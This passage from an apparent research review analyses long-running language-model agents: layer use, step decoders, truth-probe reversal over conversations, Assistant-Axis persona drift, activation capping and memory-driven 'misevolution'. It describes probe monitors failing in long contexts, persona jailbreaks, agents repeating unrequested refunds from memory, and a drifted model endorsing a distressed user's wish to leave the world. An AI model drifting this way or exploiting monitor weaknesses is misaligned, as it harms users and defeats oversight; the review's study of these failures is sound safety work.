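where $\tilde{C}_l$ is layer $l$'s contribution when the model skips layer $s$, and $p$ is a position in the text. A value of 0 means that skipping layer $s$ made no difference to layer $l$, and a value of 1 means that the change was as large as the original contribution. In a coding task run on Qwen3-30B-Thinking, few pairs of layers had a strong effect in the first turn. By the fourth turn, there were strong effects throughout the network. Cui and Luo conclude that the model uses more of its depth as the task becomes more complex.

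Context length alone could produce this result, because the formula takes a maximum. Each turn's input includes the text of earlier turns, and a language model's activations at a token don't depend on the text that follows. If researchers measure the effect position by position, as in the original method, the fourth turn's maximum covers every value from the first turn plus many new ones, so it can't be lower than the first turn's maximum, even if the new turns are easier.

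The maximum will also tend to rise if nothing about the tokens changes. Suppose that one token in a thousand has an effect above 0.8, regardless of the turn. If the tokens are independent, the chance of finding at least one such token is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%$$

in a first turn of 500 tokens, and more than 99% in a context of 5,000 tokens. Neighbouring tokens are not really independent, which slows the growth but doesn't stop it. Csordás and colleagues had a good reason for using the maximum, since a model might need some deep layers only rarely and an average would hide this. But it's a poor choice for comparing texts of different lengths.

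Cui and Luo repeated the analysis on two separate sets of tasks and ran two different models on the same recorded tasks. The result held each time, so it probably doesn't depend on one set of tasks or on a model reading its own writing. But the context grew from turn to turn in every test, so the tests don't rule out context length as the cause.

Their other measurements only partly avoid the problem. Skipping a layer for all tokens up to a chosen position changed predictions after that position more in later turns, but a longer context can contain more altered tokens, which might explain the larger effect. They also compared the direction of each layer's contribution with that of the running total. Layers switched between reinforcing and opposing the total more often in the fifth turn than in the first. This measure doesn't take a maximum, but later turns still contain more text and different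 kinds of text, such as code and tool results.

A better comparison would sample the same number of positions from each turn and report averages as well as maxima. It would also control for length, for example by padding the first turn with irrelevant text. Until someone does this, the study is only weak evidence that agents use more layers because their tasks become more complex.

### Decoding success and failure at each step

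An agent can fail a task after making several good moves, so the final result doesn't show where it went wrong. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) labelled individual steps and trained decoders to predict the labels from the agents' activations. For their agents, they trained the 2023 model Llama-2-7B on expert examples in two text-based simulations, ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and ALFWorld (household chores).

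To score a step, they let the agent continue from that point $N$ times and averaged the final rewards:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^{(i)}$$

A score of 0.7 means that the agent, continuing from there, earns 0.7 on average. To decide which scores count as success, they used conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new case with a calibration set of earlier cases. With $n_s$ successful and $n_f$ failing steps in the calibration set, the method calculates two p-values:

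$$p_s = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{successful steps with reward} \le r_t\}}{n_s + 1}, \qquad p_f = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{failing steps with reward} \ge r_t\}}{n_f + 1}$$

A low $p_s$ means the score would be unusually low for a successful step, and a low $p_f$ means it would be unusually high for a failing one. Kaur and colleagues label a step a success if $p_s$ is at least 0.1 and $p_f$ is below 0.1, and a failure if the reverse is true. They leave all other steps unlabeled. Here is an invented example with 19 successful and 19 failing calibration steps.

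| Score of the new step | Successful steps with this score or lower | Failing steps with this score or higher | $p_s$ | $p_f$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | Success |
| 0.4 | 3 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | None |
| 0.1 | 0 | 15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | Failure |

The method guarantees that it will mislabel at most 10% of successful steps as failures and at most 10% of failing steps as successes. This holds only if the new steps come from the same distribution as the calibration steps, which is doubtful for the unfamiliar tasks in one of the test sets. The guarantee also depends on how the researchers originally divided the calibration steps into successes and failures, which they don't explain.

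More than 10% of the labels can be wrong even when the guarantee holds. Suppose that, out of 100 successful steps, 40 get the label "success", 10 get "failure" and 50 get none. The guarantee holds, but 10 of the 50 labelled steps (20%) have the wrong label. The guarantee also doesn't cover the decoders, whose accuracy the researchers had to measure separately.

The decoders' accuracy was between 83% and 100% on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, between 50% and 100% on unfamiliar ones, and between 60% and 95% in ALFWorld. The test sets may have been very small. All 36 accuracies reported for ALFWorld are multiples of 5%, as they would be if each decoder were tested on 20 steps. With 20 steps, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so most of the differences between layers and steps could be due to chance.

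Kaur and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each step number, so the decoders could not use the step number as a shortcut. But they could still use which task it was. In both simulations, accuracy was highest or joint highest at the second step, when the agent had hardly begun. The decoders may have learned which tasks the agent usually fails rather than how the current attempt was going. Comparing good and bad steps within the same task would test this.

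The researchers also steered the agent once, at the third step, along the difference between activations from successful and failed attempts. This raised its accuracy in ScienceWorld by 1.1%, or about six tasks if the test used all 525 test tasks. The researchers report no comparison with a random vector, so the effect could easily be noise.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A decoder trained on short inputs may not work in the middle of a long conversation, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers, added either "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, and recorded the activations at that word. They then trained a linear decoder to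 tell true answers from false ones. With $\phi$ as the decoder's score, they calculated a margin over all the questions:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{\text{true}}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{\text{false}})\right]$$

The margin is positive when true answers generally score higher than false ones, and negative when the order has reversed.

The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of the real answer. After two examples, the margin became negative. The decoder may have detected which answer the model was supposed to give, since in normal use the expected answer is also the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new decoder on both normal and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to separate true answers from false ones in either case.

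The new decoder also reversed in two longer conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious. In the other, it made claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own answers changed similarly.

| Questions | Correct answers with no earlier conversation | Correct answers after the conversation |
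|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% (both conversations) |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The right answer to some questions about consciousness is disputed, so the chakra conversation is the clearer case.

The researchers replayed both conversations from existing scripts that Gemma hadn't written, as if it had taken part. A conversation that Gemma did have about consciousness gave similar results. The margin changed much less when the context contained a science-fiction story instead. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin switched back and forth as the model took each side. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think that the representations follow the role the model is playing and don't reflect a lasting change in the model's knowledge. Research on the Assistant Axis, a direction linked to a model's default persona,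 examines such roles more directly.

The decoder's output reversed in the same conversations as the model's answers, so the decoder might still be detecting whatever answer suits the current role. But when the researchers added a turn in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras, the margin for general questions shrank, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. This suggests that detecting role-appropriate answers isn't the whole explanation.

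Researchers could test whether the model still encodes the truth in another form by training a new decoder late in the conversation, using questions about the conversation's topic. The study covers few conversations and doesn't identify the mechanism. The reversal also appeared in Gemma's 12-billion-parameter version, but the 4-billion version showed little change, so larger models may be more prone to it.

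### What this means for a monitor

Suppose a company uses such a decoder to stop an agent whenever a statement scores below zero. At the start of a session, a false statement about the agent's task scores −2, so the monitor stops the agent. After a long conversation, the same statement scores +2 and passes, while the true statement scores −2 and causes the monitor to stop the agent. The monitor would then be worse than no monitor, because it would block corrections and let errors through.

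Testing the monitor on reference questions helps with gradual drift during training, but it could miss this failure. In the conversations where the margin reversed for questions about the topic, it stayed positive for general facts, so the monitor would have appeared to work in a test on general facts. The company would need to ask reference questions about the subject of each conversation, with that conversation in the context.

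Steering can fail in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along one direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "no". In the consciousness conversation, steering kept its usual effect, so a successful test in one long context doesn't guarantee success in another.

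Longer text can also cause a monitor to fail even when no direction reverses. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained decoders to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and found that decoders trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. One reason is that many decoders average their scores over all tokens. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores 5 and every other token scores −1. In a 200-token prompt the average is 2, which is high enough to flag the attack, but in a 10,000-token prompt it is −0.94, and the monitor misses it.

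Kramár and colleagues improved detection by using the highest scores instead of the average, which keeps a short attack visible in a long prompt. In principle, longer ordinary text then has more chances to cause a false alarm, for the same reason that Cui and Luo's measure can rise with length. The researchers also needed varied training data for their decoders to work on other kinds of input, and Google now uses such decoders in Gemini. Taking the highest score wouldn't help with a direction that has reversed, because the scores would be wrong. Training on conversations in which the direction reverses might help, but the decoder would then have to find another signal that stays the same.

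## Does an agent's persona change during a long interaction?

After its initial training, a language model can continue text in the voice of almost any character. Further training, called post-training, then teaches it to answer as one character, usually a helpful and careful assistant. Because the weights stay fixed during an interaction, any drift away from that character, called persona drift, must come from the text in the context. Researchers have looked for this drift in models' activations, in their answers to test questions and in conversations between models.

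### Finding the Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another language model to write a list of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five instructions for playing each one. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently. Each model answered every question under every instruction, giving 1,200 answers per role.

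A language model classified each answer as playing the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the middle-layer activations over all the words of each role's answers, separately for full and partial performances, which gave between 377 and 463 averages per model.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these averages differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. In all three models, the first component had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The researchers had left the model's ordinary answers out of this analysis. When they added the average for those answers, it fell very close to the consultants' end of the first component, but nearer the middle of the other leading components.

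They defined the Assistant Axis as the average for ordinary answers minus the mean of the $R$ averages for fully played roles:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar{h}_r$$

An answer's projection onto this line measures how close the model is to its default character, but it leaves out a great deal. On 18,777 replies to ordinary chat messages, the persona components explained only 19.4–33.6% of the variance in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the replies.

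Wording may affect the axis too, because a model playing a ghost writes differently from one playing a consultant. Lu and colleagues found nearly identical role averages in the version of Gemma 2 27B without post-training, and suggest that models acquire these directions from their initial training. But both versions processed the same answers, so the similarity could come from the text.

Steering experiments give better evidence that the axis affects the model's character. The researchers told the models to play roles close to the Assistant, such as debugger or lawyer, and asked them questions like "Who are you?" Without steering, Qwen gave its own name and maker. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to be a software developer called Alex Carter with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

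The researchers also tested steering on jailbreaks that assign the model a persona to get harmful answers. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3–88.5% of the time. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers, often because the model gave a harmless answer instead of refusing.

### Conversations of up to 15 turns

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the users. These simulated users asked for help with coding or writing, talked through emotional problems as if in therapy, or discussed the nature of AI. Each set had 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long. The model under study had no system prompt, the standing instructions that developers usually put at the start of the context.

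In coding and writing conversations, the projection drifted only slightly and stayed within the Assistant's usual range. It moved much further away in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

A reply's position depended strongly on the user's latest message. A regression on a numerical summary of that message explained 53–77% of the variance in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept the model near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience moved it away.

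Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's projection depends more on the latest message than on its previous projection. Their regression doesn't fully establish this because it pooled all four kinds of conversation, so some of its predictive success may come from distinguishing coding messages from therapy messages. Adding the previous projection to the regression would test the conclusion more directly.

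One of their case studies supports the conclusion, though. A jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of inside information, a persona far from the Assistant end. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, and the projection returned to the usual range. At that point Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently complied with earlier ones.

These projections come from the model's own replies, and replies about grief contain different words from replies about code. Part of the movement might reflect the topic or style of the conversation rather than a change in persona. The researchers could check this by copying the model's context at every turn and asking each copy the same question. The meaning of the axis may also shift during a conversation, as the direction for truth did in Gemma.

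### Drift and harmful replies

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether models behave more harmfully when they are further from the Assistant. In the first turn, they assigned the model one of the 275 roles and asked a harmless question. In the second, they asked one of 440 harmful questions, such as how to run a ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39–0.52 across the models.

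A correlation of that size accounts for 15–27% of the variance, and the role itself also mattered. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Because the researchers assigned the roles directly, the experiment shows how a model behaves at different distances from the Assistant, but not how a long conversation would move it to those distances.

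### Activation capping

Activation capping prevents the projection from falling below a chosen threshold $\tau$. If $v$ has length one, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 5. An activation with a projection of 8 stays as it is, because $\min(3, 0) = 0$. If the projection is 3, $\min(-2, 0) = -2$, so the rule adds $2v$ and raises the projection to 5.

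The researchers applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all past the middle of each network. It reduced harmful answers to the persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The jailbreaks originally worked 65–88% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave them working roughly a quarter to a third of the time.

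The researchers chose the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on these tests, so the results may look somewhat better than they would on new questions. The best threshold was close to the average projection of ordinary Assistant answers. If those answers are spread evenly around their average, about half would fall below the threshold, and capping would alter a lot of normal activity as well as extreme drift. A wider range of capability tests would therefore be useful.

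Lu and colleagues also took a few conversations that had gone badly and replayed the same user messages with capping. In one of the original conversations, Llama drifted over many turns with a simulated user in distress and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it identified the signs of a crisis and suggested contact with other people. Capping can therefore help in such conversations, but a few selected cases with simulated users can't show how often it would help real people.

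### ContextEcho and long coding sessions

Coding agents often work for far longer than 15 turns. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used donated records of real sessions for *CONTEXTECHO*, a benchmark first released in May 2026 and extended since. Their main example has 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. At 12 points in the session, they copied the context, asked their questions in the copy, and then discarded it.

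The main results use five questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A language model rates each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that disclaims personal preferences gets a 3, and one that commits to a favourite without any hedging gets a 0. For comparison, the same model answers after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. The drift gap over the set of questions $P$ is

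$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left(J_p^{\text{filler}} - J_p^{\text{session}}\right)$$

where $J_p$ is the rating for question $p$. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the coding session, a gap of 0.83.

Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither the developer nor reasoning training predicted the size of the gap. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, but it scored only 0.88 after filler, so its score had little room to fall. Llama 3.3 70B scored about 2.6 in both conditions, so it is a clearer case of stability.

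The models' descriptions of what they were changed little. Across six models that drifted, answers to questions such as "Who are you?" had an average gap of 0.09, compared with about 0.6 for questions about coding preferences or the relationship with the user. ContextEcho therefore mainly measures how freely a model expresses opinions and feelings, rather than its whole character.

The size of the effect also depends on which judge rates the answers. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 donated sessions, the average gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges. The judges agreed, however, on which models drifted more than others. Answer length, which can be measured without a judge, also supports an effect in some models. When asked for a single command with no introduction, several models wrote answers many times longer after the coding session than after filler.

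### How quickly the gap appears

The researchers also tested four Claude models at closely spaced points early in the main session.

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |

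Most of these figures have a margin of error of around 0.4, so small differences between rows mean little. But in three of the models most of the gap had appeared by step 25, and in Sonnet 4.5 it was there at step 1. Across the 57 sessions, the gap declined slightly over time. These results look more like a quick adjustment to a new setting than a slow drift.

Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, produced almost the same shift as the real history. Under the three-group design described earlier, this means the cause is exposure to this kind of material rather than anything specific that happened in the session. The gap was 0.68 when compared with an empty context but only 0.20 when compared with meaningless filler text, so much of the change from a fresh chat may come from simply having a long context.

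### Does compressing the context reset drift?

When a session becomes too long for the context, the harness replaces older text with a summary, which is called compaction. Ding and colleagues conclude that compaction neither meaningfully resets drift nor amplifies it, even though it might remove whatever was causing the drift. Across 169 compactions, the gap in Sonnet 5 changed by an average of only −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.02).

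Compaction doesn't reliably reset drift, but it may still reduce it. The data don't rule out a reduction of 0.07, which would be more than 40% of the average gap of about 0.17 in these sessions. In the main session, the researchers also took the later measurement 100 steps after each compaction. Drift can appear within 25 steps, so they could have missed a brief reset.

### Do the two studies conflict?

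Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models near the Assistant persona. Ding and colleagues present their long sessions as an extension of that work with the opposite result. Three of the four Claude models changed within 25 agent steps, which counts against the obvious explanation that the sessions were longer. However, nobody has published the same early measurements for the models that Lu and colleagues studied.

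The choice of models explains some of the difference. Llama 3.3 70B was stable during coding in both studies. Qwen 3 32B was stable in the coding conversations but had a gap of 0.47 in ContextEcho, with a positive gap in all 57 sessions, so there must be another reason.

The studies also measured different things. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while a model answered coding requests. ContextEcho interrupted the coding to ask about the model's preferences, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest that such personal questions can move a model away from the Assistant. An agent might write code in its usual character and still answer a personal question differently than it would in a fresh chat. The models in Lu and colleagues' study also wrote their own side of the conversation, whereas most models in ContextEcho read a session that Claude had written.

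Ding and colleagues tested whether the two measures were linked by steering Qwen along the Assistant Axis after part of a coding session. The projection moved back towards the Assistant, but the rating of Qwen's answers fell by 0.24 instead of recovering. This suggests that the axis and the ratings measure different things. The test was limited to one layer and four steering strengths, including zero. Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get useful effects.

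The findings are compatible as they stand. Researchers could test whether they conflict by running Qwen through the same long sessions, letting it write its own replies, and recording both the projection and the answers to reference questions at the same points.

### When models talk to each other

In the studies so far, one participant was always a real or simulated user. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (June 2026), Ko and Geiping instead had models debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. They wanted to know whether each model has an attractor, a characteristic way of talking that its conversations tend to settle into from different starting points.

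The researchers used a separate network to convert each reply into 384 numbers representing its meaning, so they studied the models' writing and not their activations. When two copies of the same model debated, the conversations began in a similar region of this space for every model, then moved towards regions that differed by model. When the researchers repeated selected debates with other random seeds, the conversations ended in comparable places. The same pattern appeared when the participants had no assigned side.

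Ko and Geiping also report a separation score for each model $A$. It divides the average squared distance between $A$'s final replies and those of the nearest other model, $B$, by the spread of $A$'s own final replies. They interpret values above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two groups always includes the spread within each. If $W$ is a group's spread and $\mu$ its average, the score is

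$$S = 1 + \frac{W_B + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W_A}$$

This score is above 1 even when two models end up in exactly the same place, and it equals 2 if their spreads are also equal. Four of the eight published scores are below 2, so the plots and repeated runs are better evidence of separate endpoints than this score.

When different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Some of this convergence must come from discussing the same points in the same debate. The models also influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku moved towards its partners the least, and GPT-4.1 nano moved the most. Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more than usual when debating it.

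Ko and Geiping also describe an earlier finding by Anthropic that conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the other's tendencies. If each turn strengthened a tendency by 10%, it would be almost seven times as strong after 20 turns ($1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$). In the debates that Ko and Geiping ran, however, the models' opinions didn't steadily become more extreme, so this amplification may be limited to certain models or topics.

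### Fading instructions

A persona assigned by a system prompt may weaken as the conversation grows, because the prompt makes up less and less of the context. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking four models to play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. The same models, acting as judges, rated the student's symptoms after every four turns.

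Repeating the full persona reduced drift by 35–38%, and a short reminder of it reduced drift by 22–27%. An instruction that named the specific behaviours to correct reduced drift by 87%. Repetition should help if the original instruction has faded, but most of the drift remained after either form of repetition, and the most effective instruction contained new information about what had gone wrong. The comparison is imperfect because each reminder was in the context for only one reply.

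Fading is a plausible partial explanation for changes in personas that a prompt assigns, but a weak one for changes in the default Assistant. It can't explain the drift that Lu and colleagues found, because their models had no system prompt, and it doesn't easily explain a gap at the very start of a coding session.

### Imitation of the conversation so far

Language models learn to continue text in keeping with what came before, including earlier replies in the context. A model that reads a long record of an informal, opinionated assistant may continue in the same way. In the same model, sessions from Claude Code produced about twice as much drift as sessions from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Haiku's partners took on its habit of commenting on the conversation. Gemma's representation of truth also reversed in scripted conversations that it hadn't written.

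Imitation doesn't fully explain the results. At step 1 there was little or nothing for Sonnet 4.5 to copy, and Cohere's Command R7B became slightly more reserved after reading Claude's session. In the conversations with simulated users, the latest message often had a large effect, which looks more like a model adapting to the other speaker than copying its own earlier replies.

A short reminder can counteract the effect. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens into coding sessions, and Sonnet 5's average rating rose from 1.54 to 2.91. But the reminder included the statement "You don't have aesthetic preferences", which nearly states the answers to the test questions. Exchanges with the same structure but on unrelated topics, such as converting kilometres to metres, raised the rating to between 1.90 and 2.16. Some of the improvement therefore came from the interruption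 and the example of a terse reply.

### Loosely fixed post-training

Lu and colleagues argue that post-training moves a model towards the Assistant persona but only loosely ties it there. The large differences between models support this. When given the same session to read, Haiku 4.5 changed a great deal, while Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. But such models also differ in size, architecture and initial training, so we can't tell from this comparison whether post-training is responsible.

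This explanation and imitation could both be correct. The conversation would determine which way a model's persona shifts, and post-training would determine how strongly the model resists the shift. To test this, researchers could give copies of one base model different post-training, have them read the same conversations, and compare how far their personas shift. Training can also change a model's traits directly, but that change would persist in a new conversation.

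For the default Assistant, the evidence best supports the view that models adapt to the current conversation, some more readily than others. None of these experiments shows a persona change that lasts beyond the context. Qwen returned to the Assistant range after a few ordinary requests, which suggests that the change can be temporary even within a conversation.

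## What happens when experience is stored in memory or trained into the weights?

An agent's experience outlasts a session only if the harness saves it in external memory or further training builds it into the weights. Most researchers have tested how such experience changes the agent's behaviour, and far fewer have recorded the agent's activations.

### How an agent's memory works

Luo and colleagues classify memory systems by how much they process an agent's past. The simplest systems save whole trajectories, the sequences of observations and actions from each task. Others have a model review each trajectory and save a corrected version. The most abstract compare many similar trajectories and extract a few general rules. After a complaint about a late parcel, a customer service agent might save the full transcript, a note that it forgot to check the tracking number, or the rule "check tracking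 before offering a refund".

To find relevant records, the harness usually converts the new request and each stored one into vectors (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) gives the score of record $i$ for a request $q$ as

$$\text{Score}(q, i) = w_i \cos(v_q, v_i)$$

where $v_q$ and $v_i$ are the vectors and $w_i$ is the record's importance, from 0 to 1. The harness puts the highest-scoring records into the context. Suppose the transcript has a similarity of 0.9 to a new request and the rule has 0.7. Most systems weight all records equally, so the transcript comes first. If the transcript's weight is only 0.5, its score falls to 0.45 and the rule comes first. Two agents with identical records can therefore read different ones and act differently.

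In mem0, an open-source memory system, a language model extracts facts from conversations and decides whether to add, update or delete records. Such decisions can be wrong, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) recommends preventing agents from editing their memories and letting users read, delete and detach them. Detachable memory also lets researchers run the same agent with and without its memories.

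### When accumulated records change behaviour

Stored experience can improve an agent's performance, depending on which model writes it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, tested Qwen3-4B on questions that require searching the web. On one benchmark, it answered 16.6% correctly without stored experience, 18.5% with lessons it had written itself and 25.9% with lessons written by DeepSeek-V4, a stronger model. On a second benchmark, its own lessons lowered its score from 13.6% to 11.7%.

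Records can also make an agent less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call harmful changes that arise as an agent learns from its own work "misevolution". They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B do three rounds of ordinary software tasks and summarise its strategies, then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of requests without the strategies in its context and 54.4% with them. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

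The model's weights didn't change, so the added text must have caused the difference. But the researchers didn't report a comparison with unrelated text of the same length. Perhaps any long block of coding advice would have made the model treat a harmful request as another programming task. Telling the model to use the memories only as references raised its refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below the original level.

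In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories in which a questionable action had earned good feedback, such as offering refunds that nobody had requested. Leading models often repeated the action when it was against the interests of the user or the company, but never took it without the histories. So models will follow misleading records, but the experiment doesn't measure how often agents accumulate them, because the researchers wrote the histories.

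They also simulated a service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. An abrupt change is plausible because a new record can enter the context for every similar request as soon as the harness saves it. Deleting the record of that refund and repeating the test would show whether it caused the change.

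*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) recommends two controls for studies of this kind. One is an agent that does the same tasks without saving anything, and the other is the experienced agent tested with its saved state switched off. If the agent's weights are frozen, the two controls should score the same apart from random variation.

Researchers also need to check whether the agent saved anything. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) found that two agent systems often changed their saved state between tasks, while a third could update its state but never did in the recorded runs. A changed state doesn't prove that the agent learned anything useful, so the benchmark also tests agents on new tasks.

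### Recordings with and without memory

Mao and colleagues come closest to recording an agent's activations with and without its memory. In Qwen-3 models, they looked for internal features that contribute to writing, managing and reading records. In the 8-billion-parameter version, one group of features near the end of the network mattered both for extracting facts and for answering from them. The researchers computed a memory direction by subtracting this group's activations on prompts without memories from its activations on prompts with them.

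They then steered the models along this direction on questions where a stored fact contradicted what the model had learned in training. In the 14-billion-parameter version, subtracting the direction at the greatest strength reduced the preference for the stored answer by 0.84, and adding it increased the preference by 0.40. In the 8-billion-parameter version, subtracting it had a similar effect (−0.85), but adding it barely changed the preference (−0.09).

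As a control, Mao and colleagues supplied the same facts as ordinary text, without presenting them as memories. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.74 with the memory direction, compared with an upper bound of 0.94 estimated from split halves of the data. They conclude that models process memories with the mechanisms they already use for any supplied text, but along a direction specific to memories.

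The steering results for the second part of that conclusion are puzzling. Adding the memory direction to memory prompts changed the preference by −2.30, which by the paper's definition is a move away from the stored answer. The direction clearly affects the output, but it doesn't seem to control reliance on memory in a simple way.

This study compared prompts at one point in time. No published study appears to have tracked an agent's activations as its records accumulated, both with and without those records. Such an experiment could use an agent with frozen weights and save a copy of its memory every ten sessions. For each copy, the researcher would present the same reference inputs in four conditions.

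| Text added before the reference input | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Check that nothing else has changed |
| The agent's own records | Measure the total effect of its memory |
| Records of unrelated work, equally long | Measure the effect of length and layout |
| The agent's records, presented as ordinary text | Measure the effect of calling them memories |

Suppose the agent has learned to offer unnecessary refunds. If a decoder detects the plan to offer one only when the agent's own records are in the context, and ablating the direction it reads stops the refunds, the records probably cause the refunds through that representation of the plan. The researcher should keep the retrieved records fixed while recording activations, and test separately whether the harness retrieves different records as the memory grows.

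The decoder also needs to be compared with a text-only baseline, because the records may state the plan explicitly. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) made this comparison for agents that had to keep track of which files were locked. Decoders trained on activations scored 0.79, and a simple classifier that used only the transcript scored 0.77. The difference was too small to show that the activations added any information.

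### Experience stored as a steering vector

Experience can also be saved as a vector and added to the model's activations during similar tasks. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) builds such vectors from contrasting past experiences and retrieves the ones that suit the current task, without adding text or changing the weights. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) supports storing skills and dispositions as vectors and facts as text. For example, a vector can make a model more cautious, but it is a poor way to store a customer's address. The vectors are easy to remove, but users can't read them as they can a note.

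### Distilling experience into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave without its notes as it would behave with them. A copy of the model with the notes in its context acts as the teacher, and the student sees the same task without them. In the version that Chen and colleagues recommend, the teacher does the task and training reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{teacher's runs}} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\Vert\, q_t)$$

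where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each possible output at step $t$. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is 0 when these probabilities are identical.

Take the agent whose note told it to start the database before running tests. Suppose that it starts the database first with a probability of 0.9 when it has the note and 0.2 when it doesn't. The divergence is

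$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.15$$

Training raises the student's 0.2 towards 0.9, which brings the divergence towards 0. After that, deleting the note no longer restores the old behaviour.

### Three cycles of internalisation

In June 2026, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of repeating this process. In each cycle, the current model worked on web-search tasks, a language model summarised the results as lessons, and training built the lessons into the next model. The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen3-4B answered correctly without notes after writing and selecting the lessons itself.

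| Benchmark | Lessons given to the teacher | Before | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebWalkerQA | Same lessons throughout the task | 16.6 | 21.0 | 18.7 | 8.5 |
| WebWalkerQA | Lessons selected at each step | 16.6 | 29.0 | 28.5 | 30.0 |
| GAIA | Same lessons throughout the task | 13.6 | 15.9 | 11.3 | 6.5 |
| GAIA | Lessons selected at each step | 13.6 | 22.7 | 24.0 | 24.6 |

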